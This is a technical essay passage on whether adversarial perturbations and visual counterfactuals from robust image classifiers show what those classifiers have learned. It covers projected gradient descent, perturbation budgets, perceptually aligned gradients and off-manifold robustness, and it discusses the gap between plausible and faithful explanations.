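# Testing whether adversarial perturbations show what an image classifier has learned

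## Adversarial perturbations and what they are taken to explain

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "7", to a picture. Most are deep neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, computed from the classifier and usually limited in size, that alters the classifier's output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such perturbations for deep networks in 2014 and called the effect counter-intuitive because a person could not see the change. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that random noise must be very strong to fool a typical network, whereas a small computed perturbation that does so exists for virtually any image.

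Most of the research treats these perturbations as a security problem, but some also treats them as evidence about the classifier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the perturbations reflect how a network decides and are more than loopholes. They point out that perturbations computed for one network often fool another trained on the same data, and that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images. It is then easy to read the edited image (the original with the perturbation, or any other computed change, applied) as a picture of what the classifier has learned, especially when the edited image looks like the new class.

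In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, for example, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a postal service that sorts letters with a digit classifier and inspects edited digits to learn how the classifier works. In one pair of images, the visible difference is a line at the lower left, the stroke that separates a six from a five. Freiesleben takes the pair to show that the classifier gives this stroke major importance, and adds that the postal service might credit the classifier with a robust understanding of digits. Both conclusions could be true, but the edited digit alone is not enough to establish either, partly because of how an algorithm finds such an edit.

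### Classifiers, margins and budgets

The final layer of a ten-class network produces ten numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all ten exponentials. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and the classifier returns that class as its label.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) sets up its attack using the margin of a class, which is the class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier assigns the class whose margin is positive. Pushing an image towards a chosen target class therefore means raising that class's margin above zero.

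An attacker uses the input gradient to decide how to change each pixel. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen output (a logit, a margin, or the training loss) changes as that pixel gets brighter while the others stay fixed. Training also computes gradients, but with respect to the network's parameters, which an attack leaves unchanged.

A norm measures the size of the change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The maximum-change norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any pixel, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have.

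### How an attack finds a perturbation

A targeted attack is an optimisation problem. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, state it as a search for the closest image that gets the wanted label. Given an image x with label y, a target class y′ and a distance d, find the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where f is the classifier. The solution lies just across the decision boundary, the border between the regions of images that get different labels. Many attacks turn the problem round. They fix the budget and look for the perturbation δ that

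minimises L(x + δ, y′) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where the loss L is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. This version can end far beyond the boundary, at an image that the classifier labels with great confidence. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network of realistic size, but gradient methods find good approximate solutions with little trouble.

The standard gradient method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in an untargeted form that raises the loss on the true label. The targeted form lowers the loss on the target label and otherwise works the same way:

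1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the current image through the classifier and compute the loss for the target label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction lowers the loss. (Under an L2 budget the move follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.)
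5. Project the result back into the budget. Under a maximum-change budget this means resetting any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. Under an L2 budget it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out.

A round with a maximum-change budget is x′ ← Π(x′ − α · sign ∇L(x′, y′)), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks of seven steps, each of size 2, with a budget of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. Seven such steps could change a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

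The same researchers restarted their untargeted attack from many random points around single images, sometimes 100,000. The final losses clustered tightly, but two perturbations typically lay about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, at angles close to 90 degrees. The perturbation in any one edited image is therefore one of a great many the algorithm could have returned. The others would have raised the loss about as much while having almost nothing in common with it pixel by pixel.

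For each batch of images, adversarial training computes the perturbations within the budget that raise the loss most, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In symbols, it minimises over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ in the budget. The aim is a robust classifier, whose decision small perturbations seldom change. A classifier trained without any such measure is a standard classifier. Adversarial training gives only partial robustness and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for a network of the same family after standard training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. Perturbations computed from robust classifiers often look like the target class,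 which is a large part of their appeal as explanations.

### A two-pixel example

If an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier's margin for the target class is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, the input gradient is (3, 4) for every image. These two weights therefore fully describe how the margin responds to the pixels.

Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.2. The best perturbation points along the gradient, (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Scaled to the budget, the perturbation is 0.2 × (3, 4) / 5 = (0.12, 0.16), and it raises the margin by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.0. If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel to 0.2, the best perturbation is (0.2, 0.2), because a smaller change to either pixel would raise the margin less. The margin then rises by 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4.

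What a perturbation shows depends on the budget as well as on the classifier. The L2 perturbation shows the weights in their true ratio. The maximum-change perturbation does not show the ratio at all, and a classifier with weights (1, 100) would have produced the same (0.2, 0.2). An L1 budget of 0.2 goes entirely to the second pixel, for a gain of 0.8, and a viewer who saw only (0, 0.2) might conclude that the first pixel does not matter. The choice of budget can also determine whether the classification flips. If the target's margin starts at −1.2, only the maximum-change perturbation raises it above zero.

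Many deep networks are piecewise linear. Elliott and colleagues point out that if an image and its nearest L2 adversarial example lie on the same linear piece, the difference between them is proportional to the gradient. A small L2 perturbation then closely resembles the gradient at that image.

Their experiments also provide a full-sized counterpart to the two-pixel case. They attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an ordinary L2 penalty, then added a second penalty on changes to the network's intermediate layers. The perturbations stayed invisible but gathered on the object in the photograph. They drew a box around the main perturbed region and counted a failure whenever it overlapped too little with the box marking the object. The failure rate was 0.46 with the ordinary penalty and 0.43 with the added one. This modest improvement came from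 changing the attack's penalties while the classifier stayed the same.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

The use of such edits as explanations has a separate origin. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2018. In their example, an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A visual counterfactual is an edited image offered to show what would have to change in a picture for the classifier to decide differently.

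Counterfactuals and adversarial examples share a formula. Freiesleben writes it as finding the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y′), where d′ measures how far the output is from the desired one and λ sets the weight of that distance relative to staying close to the original input. Wachter and her co-authors conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared specific algorithms. They identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

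People want different things from an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation. In their review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), Verma and colleagues write that an attacker wants an imperceptible change, while an explainer wants one that involves few features, stays near real data and is something a person could act on. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021), Schut, Key and colleagues write that only the counterfactual has to be interpretable.

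Browne and Swift doubt that extra requirements on the change can turn an adversarial perturbation into an explanation. They cite attacks that alter a single pixel, a very small change that still explains nothing to the viewer. They argue that the loan explanation works because "income" already means something to the applicant, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to anybody. Freiesleben replies that attackers do target tables of meaningful variables, and that some methods seem to give meaningful counterfactuals for images. Those are fair objections to using meaning to define the difference between explanations and adversarial perturbations, but they don't address what Browne and Swift's argument implies for reading edited images. The algorithm returns a named variable for the loan but only pixel values for the image, so the name ("it added whiskers") is the viewer's interpretation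 and can be wrong.

Freiesleben's own criterion for distinguishing adversarial examples from counterfactuals is the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. To show this, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is right about every image that has a right answer. It has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For a handwritten 3, the nearest image that it labels 9 really is a 9. The argument succeeds as a point about definitions, but it also exposes a problem with visual counterfactuals. If an edit turns a 3 into a convincing 9, every accurate digit classifier will label it 9, whichever strokes or textures the classifier relies on. The more convincingly an edit depicts the target class, the less the change in label helps distinguish between explanations of how the classifier works.

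Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to stay closer to the original input than an attack must, because unnecessary changes can be mistaken for causes of the decision. Suppose the edited loan application changes the applicant's gender along with some other entry, and the classifier ignores gender. The other entry flips the decision, but gender appears to be a cause too. This matters especially for images, since an edited photograph may change thousands of pixels at once, and many of those changes could be irrelevant to the decision.

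### Four claims about one edited image

Suppose that an edit gives a dog whiskers and the classifier's answer changes from "dog" to "cat". A viewer may take the image to support any of four claims:

- Sensitivity: the output changes when this pattern enters this image.
- Use: the classifier relies on the pattern when it labels natural images.
- Prediction: the pattern goes with the label in the data.
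- Recognition: people see the pattern as belonging to the class.

The flip shows only that the classifier is sensitive to the edit as a whole. If the algorithm also altered the texture of the fur too faintly to see, that change may have caused the flip that was attributed to the whiskers.

A classifier can be sensitive to a pixel without using it to classify natural images. In the two-pixel classifier, suppose x₁ is a pixel at the edge of the frame that is black, with value 0, in every natural image. The term 3x₁ then contributes nothing to the classifier's decisions on natural images. The L2 attack still changes that pixel by 0.12, because the weights determine the attack's direction regardless of which pixel values occur in practice.

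A feature can also predict the label without a classifier benefiting from it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct an artificial task with a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label with a fixed probability, say 95%. Many weak features are mostly noise, each shifted very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.04 and with noise of standard deviation 1, a classifier that averages them all is right more than 99% of the time. Changing each feature by at most 0.08 is enough to reverse every shift and bring that classifier's accuracy below 1%. Features like these, which predict the label but whose link to it a small perturbation can reverse, are called non-robust features. Adversarial training on the same data yields a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same as using the strong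 feature alone. It gets no benefit from the weak features, even though together they still predict the label better than the strong one does. Tsipras and colleagues also observe that when training data are limited, a classifier can come to use weak features that are only noise in the sample and do not predict the label.

Only evidence from people can show that people recognize a feature in an edited image. A high flip rate, the share of edited images that the classifier moves to a new class, is not evidence of this. Similarly, a viewer's recognition of whiskers is not evidence that the classifier uses them. In Freiesleben's example, the postal service recognizes a stroke and sees the label change. It then concludes that the classifier uses the stroke, and from there draws a conclusion about understanding, without making any further observation.

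### Realism, salience, plausibility and faithfulness

Four terms describe how good an edited image or an explanation is, and writers often use one in place of another. Realism is how much an edited image resembles a natural image, usually one of the target class. Schut and colleagues define it as p(x′ | y′), the likelihood of the edited image among training images of the target class. In their example of a handwritten 9 edited towards a 4, an unrealistic result does not resemble a normal 4. They treat ambiguity as a separate fault, where the image could pass for either digit. Their definition of realism compares an image with data and does not measure what the classifier's decision depends on.

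Salience is how readily a person notices the change and recognises it as a feature of a class. It can vary independently of realism. An imperceptible perturbation has no salience and leaves a photograph as realistic as it was. Crude black stripes painted on a horse are salient, but the result does not look like a photograph of a zebra.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the classifier's output depends on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, stress that the two need not go together. Their example is heatmaps, images that mark the regions an explanation method considers decisive. A sensible-looking heatmap may come from a sound classifier accurately explained, or from a flawed classifier when a faulty explanation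 method hides the flaw. An odd-looking heatmap may come from a flawed classifier accurately explained, or from a sound classifier badly explained. By their count, a person who judges by the heatmap's appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four cases.

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a classifier labels photographs "ship" whenever it detects open water, and an explanation method traces strong edges. The method would outline the hull, and viewers would find that convincing even though the classifier doesn't use hulls. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The averaging classifier in the task of Tsipras and colleagues gives each of 10,000 features the same tiny weight, so an exact account of it, drawn as an image, is a uniform grey in which nobody would see the class.

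In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) accepted that robust classifiers give more plausible attribution maps (arrays with an importance score for every pixel) and asked whether the maps are also more faithful. They compared a standard network with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which carries uncertainty about its parameters through its calculations. To test a map, they added a faint copy of it to the image and measured how far accuracy fell. The Bayesian network did consistently well with the plain input gradient, but robust networks in general showed no reliable advantage.

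The result is only suggestive. None of the three networks was adversarially trained. The test also favours the input gradient, because adding a map to an image perturbs it, and the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small perturbation changes the output fastest. Of the four claims, the test addresses the one about sensitivity, and a map could score well on it while marking pixels like the black one at the edge of the frame.

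## Realistic perturbations from robust classifiers

When an attack alters an image to fool a standard classifier, the result usually looks like the original photograph with some noise added. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust classifiers give very different results, and much of the case for reading perturbations as explanations starts from this finding. They first plotted the input gradient of the loss for individual images, with no processing except rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

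They then ran projected gradient descent with budgets that were mostly far larger than those used in training. On a version of ImageNet with classes merged into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird", they trained with an L2 budget of 1 and edited images with a budget of 40. The attack was untargeted, so it did not aim for a particular new class. Images edited using robust networks could often pass for another class, while the same budget with standard networks produced noisy copies of the originals. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the procedure changes the pixels that most influence the prediction and so hints at how the network makes it. They were more cautious about the gradient plots, which they called exploratory.

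### From untargeted attacks to chosen classes

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) chose the target class themselves. They adversarially trained one ResNet-50, a common type of image network, for each dataset. They then edited images by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. The edited images resembled the target classes, including when the starting images were picked at random from the test set. The same method turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges, filled in erased patches, and made rough sketches of animals look like photographs.

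These edits are very large. For one set, the training budget was 3.5 and the editing budget was 300. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, no two images can be further apart than √150,528, or about 388, so a budget of 300 hardly limits the edits.

Adversarial training turned out not to be essential. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the image. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

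f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Their network had seen noisy images in training but no adversarial ones. Edits with an L2 budget of 40 again looked like the target class. With a large σ the attack tended to paint one coherent object, and with a small σ it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Images that they synthesised from a blurry starting point often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, came out as several overlapping dishes.

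Smoothing also guarantees that the classifier's label cannot change within a distance of (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed classifier's two highest scores and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The edits went about sixty times as far, so they show how the classifier responds far outside the region where its robustness is guaranteed.

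In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Maximilian Augustin, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein moved from image synthesis to explanation by offering edits of this kind as visual counterfactuals. They trained the classifier to be robust around natural training images and to have low confidence around images that belong to none of its classes.

Researchers call the underlying property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients whose pattern a person recognises as belonging to the class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term covers more than one observation. Some writers use it for a gradient that highlights the relevant parts of the object already in the picture, and others use it for the ability to produce a new object by following the gradient for many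 steps. A gradient of the first kind, such as one that traces a dog's outline, shows where the loss is sensitive. Only the second observation supports reading the edit as a picture of the target class, because an edit that turns the dog into a cat seems to show what a cat is.

### The argument from realism

The usual inference from these pictures has three steps:

1. The algorithm computes the edit from the classifier alone, without an image generator to supply natural detail.
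2. The edited image looks like the target class.
3. Therefore the classifier has learned the features of that class.

If an edited image has whiskers that the original lacked, the argument that they came from the classifier is mostly right, but the classifier is not the source of everything in the picture. Santurkar and colleagues generated new images of a class from random seeds, which they drew from a normal distribution fitted to real images of that class. The seeds therefore already contained the class's typical colours and rough layout. A photograph provides even more, since a dog already has fur, four legs and a plausible background before the attack begins to turn it into a cat. The difference between the original and edited images is better evidence of what the classifier contributed than the edited image alone, which includes features that were already in the photograph.

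The claim that the edits look like the target class rested mainly on the researchers' own judgement of their pictures. Santurkar and colleagues also computed two standard scores for their generated ImageNet images, with conflicting results. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. Their robust classifier scored 259.0, while BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, scored 233.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a separate network, and lower is better. On this measure the robust classifier did worse, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers' plausible explanation is that their images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples often fool other classifiers too, so the classifier used for the Inception Score may have been confident for the wrong reasons.

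Even if everyone agreed that the edits look right, the conclusion would need more support. The ImageNet network that produced these pictures was only 45% accurate. Its makers took this as a sign of how rich its internal representation was, since it could still generate features of 1,000 classes. But the low accuracy also shows that a convincing picture reveals little about recognition, because changing an image to raise a network's zebra score can produce a good zebra even if the network mislabels more than half of the photographs it is given.

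Saying that a classifier has "learned the features" is also somewhat ambiguous. The edit shows only that the classifier is sensitive to all of the changes together, whereas the conclusion of the argument from realism is that the classifier uses the visible features. Whether this conclusion follows depends on which quantity the attack optimised, why the gradient looks natural, and what else changed along with those features.

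### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised an objection that needs only a few lines of algebra. Let fᵢ(x) be the logit for class i. The softmax gives that class the probability

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(g(x)). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities and labels stay the same for every image. However, the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, two classifiers can give the same probabilities for every image while the gradients of their individual logits are completely different.

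A two-pixel image with two classes makes this concrete. Suppose the logit for "cat" has the gradient (1, 0) and the logit for "dog" has the gradient (−1, 0). Only the first pixel matters to the decision. Add a function with the gradient (0, 5) to both logits. The gradient for "cat" becomes (1, 5), the gradient for "dog" becomes (−1, 5), and a plot of either would suggest that the second pixel matters most. The difference between them is

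(1, 5) − (−1, 5) = (2, 0),

the same as before.

The choice of objective directly affects the edit. With an L2 budget of 1, an attack that raises the original "cat" logit moves the image by (1, 0), and the margin of "cat" over "dog" rises by 2. After the shared function is added, the attack moves along (1, 5), which has length √26, so the scaled perturbation is about (0.20, 0.98) and the margin rises by only 0.39. Nearly all of the visible change is now in a pixel that has no effect on the label.

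An attack that follows the cross-entropy loss avoids this problem. The loss for target class t has the gradient

∇L = −∇fₜ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ.

Adding g to every logit adds −∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, +∇g to the second, so the gradient doesn't change. In the example, if both classes have a probability of one half, the gradient is −(1, 0) + ½(1, 0) + ½(−1, 0) = (−1, 0) before g is added and −(1, 5) + ½(1, 5) + ½(−1, 5) = (−1, 0) afterwards. Adding g also doesn't affect an attack on the difference between two logits, because g cancels there too.

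The objection therefore applies mainly to the pictures from Kaur and colleagues, who mostly maximised a single logit, averaged over the added noise. Tsipras and colleagues followed the loss, and Santurkar and colleagues followed the cross-entropy, so their pictures are not affected. Kaur and colleagues chose the logit because the results looked more like the target class than those from cross-entropy. The objective that can pick up irrelevant structure thus gave the better images, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the pictures as explanations. This does not prove that a shared function was responsible, because Kaur and colleagues had only a biased estimate of the smoothed classifier's cross-entropy gradient, and the bias may also have made the cross-entropy images worse.

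A viewer can partly check for a shared function by comparing edits of one photograph towards several classes. The term ∇g is the same whichever class the attack targets, so if it adds whiskers when the target is "cat", it will also add them in the first steps towards "truck".

Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest that, in practice, such a function might reflect how natural an image looks in general. A logit can be read as a measure, up to a constant, of how common an image is among images of its class. The softmax only compares classes, so any part of the logits that reflects this general naturalness does not affect the decision. An edit that raises a single logit can still be shaped by that part. The edit would then look natural because the logits contain a rough model of natural images, which the classifier does not need for its labels.

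To see whether this matters in real networks, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second was trained with an extra term, known as score matching, that pulls the logit gradients towards those of the true distribution of images. The third had a term with the opposite effect, and the fourth had a term that penalized the length of the gradient. They then started from random inputs, changed them to raise one logit, and had an independently trained classifier label the results.

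| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images given the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network with by far the worst images was slightly more accurate on photographs than the score-matched network, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with better images. The central point is that the same decisions are compatible with any logit gradients. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the algebra, because the four networks don't make identical decisions. The researchers also acknowledge that none of the generated images looked realistic.

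They also warn in their appendix that a small, high-frequency ripple in the loss can greatly change its gradient. Adding ε sin(mx) with height ε = 0.001 and frequency m = 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 anywhere, but can change its slope at a pixel by as much as 10. A plot of the loss gradient at one image could therefore be misleading, even though shared functions do not affect the cross-entropy. A large edit is less vulnerable. If it lowers the loss from 5 to 0.1, the ripple can account for at most 0.002 of the fall, although it may have added some useless changes to the edit.

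### Why robust gradients look natural

Cross-entropy edits from robust classifiers look realistic too, so the shared function cannot be the whole explanation. Srinivas and colleagues proposed another, which they call off-manifold robustness. Almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all images. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a thin curved surface within that space. Some small changes to a photograph of a dog stay on the surface and produce another natural image, such as one with a slightly darker coat. Others, such as adding speckle, move the image off the surface. A classifier has off-manifold robustness if its output changes much less when an image moves off the surface than when it moves along it.

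The definition compares two averages. Add small random noise u to an image and measure the average squared change in the output f. Then keep only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, and measure again. The ratio is

average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

Very small noise u changes the output by approximately ∇f · u. If every pixel's noise has variance σ², the denominator is σ²‖∇f‖² and the numerator is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The ratio is therefore ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖². If a classifier hardly responds to off-surface noise, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface, so an attack that takes a small step along that gradient produces something close to another natural image. The proof covers only very small noise, and extending it to large edits requires assuming that the surface does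 not curve too sharply.

The earlier two-pixel classifier, with weights (3, 4) and a first pixel that is black in every natural image, shows how training could produce this property. Natural images vary only in the second pixel, so the off-surface part of the gradient is (3, 0) and the ratio is 9/25 = 0.36. If training penalizes the squared length of the gradient, reducing the 3 to zero lowers the penalty without changing the output on any natural image. Reducing the 4 also lowers the penalty, but it weakens the response needed to fit the labels. Training will therefore remove the 3 first, and the edit will then leave the black pixel unchanged. Srinivas and colleagues make the same argument for deep networks, with experimental support but no rigorous proof.

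In their experiments on CIFAR-10, they trained 18-layer networks with several methods and many strengths of robustness. They estimated the directions along the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To measure how natural a gradient looked, they compared it with the corresponding gradient from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using an automatic measure of visual similarity. As the strength of the robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

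- Weak robustness: the network is accurate, but it still responds strongly to off-surface changes, and its gradients look like noise.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: the response to off-surface changes has fallen well below the response along the surface. Accuracy remains good, and the gradients look most natural. (The name refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for the data.)
- Excessive robustness: the network no longer responds properly to changes along the surface either. Accuracy drops sharply and the gradients look less natural again.

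The pattern held across the training methods. On a small version of ImageNet, too much robustness likewise reduced both accuracy and how closely the gradients resembled the diffusion model's. More robustness therefore does not always make gradients more realistic. A weakness of this evidence is that the similarity measure is based on another network's internal activations. Earlier work found that the measure agrees well with human judgements, but Srinivas and colleagues did not ask people to judge these particular gradients.

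Roy Ganz, Bahjat Kawar and Michael Elad tested the converse in 2023, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*. According to Srinivas and colleagues, the paper showed that training a network to have approximately aligned gradients can make it more robust. This makes it less likely that the link is a side effect of one training method. It also shows that researchers can train a network directly to have natural-looking gradients. In such a network, those gradients are poor independent evidence that it classifies by the features in the picture.

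Realism is some evidence about what a classifier has learned. An attack makes whatever changes lower its loss fastest within the budget. If faint speckle could raise the "cat" score more quickly than whiskers and pointed ears, the attack would add speckle, as it does with standard classifiers. So when a cross-entropy attack with no outside help produces something natural, the classifier must respond only weakly to a huge number of unnatural changes. This rules out many of the ways a standard classifier can go wrong, but it doesn't show which of the natural changes the classifier needs.

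### Features that appear together

Suppose that whiskers and pointed ears have strengths w and e, which are equal in every natural image, including the training images. One classifier computes its "cat" score from the whiskers alone, as 1 × w. Another uses both features, as 0.5w + 0.5e. Since w = e, the two classifiers give the same score to every natural image, so testing them on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish them.

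Training with an L2 budget does distinguish between the two classifiers, because the mixed one is harder to fool. The squared length of its weights is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for the whisker classifier. Its gradient, (0.5, 0.5), also points in the direction in which natural images vary. Srinivas and colleagues note that, more generally, a linear classifier trained with a penalty on its squared weights ends up with weights that are a combination of the training images. Robust training thus pushes the classifier to spread its reliance across features that occur together, so an edit will draw all of them.

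In this example the edit is accurate because the mixed classifier does use the ears. In a photograph, however, a viewer can't tell from a realistic edit whether each visible feature contributes to the decision or one feature mostly determines it. The attack may make a small change to the ears that greatly affects the decision and a large change to the fur that barely affects it, and the viewer will probably notice the fur.

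Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers on a dataset of horses and zebras. When they trained with an L2 budget, the edits changed stripes and coats, as a person would expect. When they trained with a maximum-change budget, the edit from zebra to horse did not produce a plausible horse, and the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. The researchers listed this as a failed translation, and it did fail as a picture of a horse. As an explanation, though, it may be the most useful edit in their study, because it points to a shortcut that the accuracy figures would not reveal. The role of the sky is still only an interpretation of the picture and would need a separate test.

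The case also shows a risk in selecting edits for their looks. Both classifiers were robust and learned from the same photographs, but only one produced attractive edits. A researcher who keeps adjusting the training until the edits show realistic horses may end up with a better classifier, or may only have discarded the one whose edits exposed a problem.

The theory of off-manifold robustness has the same difficulty. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier respond only to the signal. To test whether robust networks behave similarly, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor and put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise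 on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This is good evidence that robust training helps a network disregard something irrelevant.

But a background that correlates with the label is also signal by this definition. If most of the horses in a dataset stand under a blue sky and most of the zebras do not, the sky carries information about the label, and even the best classifier for that dataset may respond to it. Whiskers, ears and fur are signal too. The researchers accept that when the whole image is signal, we should not expect the gradients to pick out the important parts. Finding out which part determines the classifier's decision requires an experiment that removes or transplants one part at a time.

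### From a robust classifier to a standard one

Many of the classifiers that people want to explain are standard ones. The edit that people can read is the one made with a robust classifier, but it may not show what a standard classifier trained on the same data has learned. In the whisker example, if the standard classifier uses only the whiskers, the robust classifier's edit will show the ears as well. Reading that edit as an explanation of the standard classifier would be wrong, even though the two classifiers agree on every natural image.

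Tsipras and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens, a task simple enough that they could inspect the weights. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust classifier gave none to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain threshold. A perturbation made with the robust classifier would leave those pixels out, so it would not show viewers that the standard classifier used them. The researchers concluded that robust and standard classifiers may depend on very different sets of features.

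Srinivas and Fleuret found some evidence in the other direction. They used the gradients from each of their four CIFAR-100 networks to pick the least important pixels of an image, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the result. The gradients from the score-matched network and from the network with the gradient-length penalty identified the pixels that mattered least to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did, so some information does carry over from one network to another.

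The test concerned pixels that can be removed without much harm. Networks trained on the same photographs may well agree about those, since plain background is likely to be unimportant to all of them, but they could still use different parts of the object itself. Anyone who claims, based on a robust classifier's edit, that a standard classifier recognises cats by their ears therefore needs to test that claim on the standard classifier.

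### Overlap with regions that people have marked

Some researchers, including Elliott and colleagues, score perturbations by how well the changed region matches a box that people have drawn around the object, instead of relying on a viewer's judgement. The score is easy to compute and repeatable, and it prevents researchers from choosing a few attractive examples. But it measures whether the changes fall where people see the object, so it measures salience and only indirectly faithfulness.

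If the classifier that associates horses with blue sky does rely on the sky, a faithful edit changes the sky and leaves the horse alone. That change lies outside the box, so it counts as a failure. A misleading method that always outlined the largest animal in the picture would count as a success. Faithful explanations score well only if the classifier relies on the object, and whether it does is usually what the explanation was meant to establish.

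Even when the classifier relies on the object, the box doesn't show which of the object's features the classifier uses. Whiskers, ears and coat all lie inside the box around a cat, so edits that change any one of them could get the same score. Photographers also tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, so a box drawn in the centre of every photograph, without any classifier, would overlap with many of the marked boxes. A fair evaluation should report how well that simple rule does.

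Elliott and colleagues improved their score slightly by adding a penalty to the attack. The penalty may have made the edits more faithful by removing changes that exploited quirks of the network, or it may just have made them tidier. Measuring overlap with a box cannot show which explanation is correct.

### How far class regions exceed what people recognise

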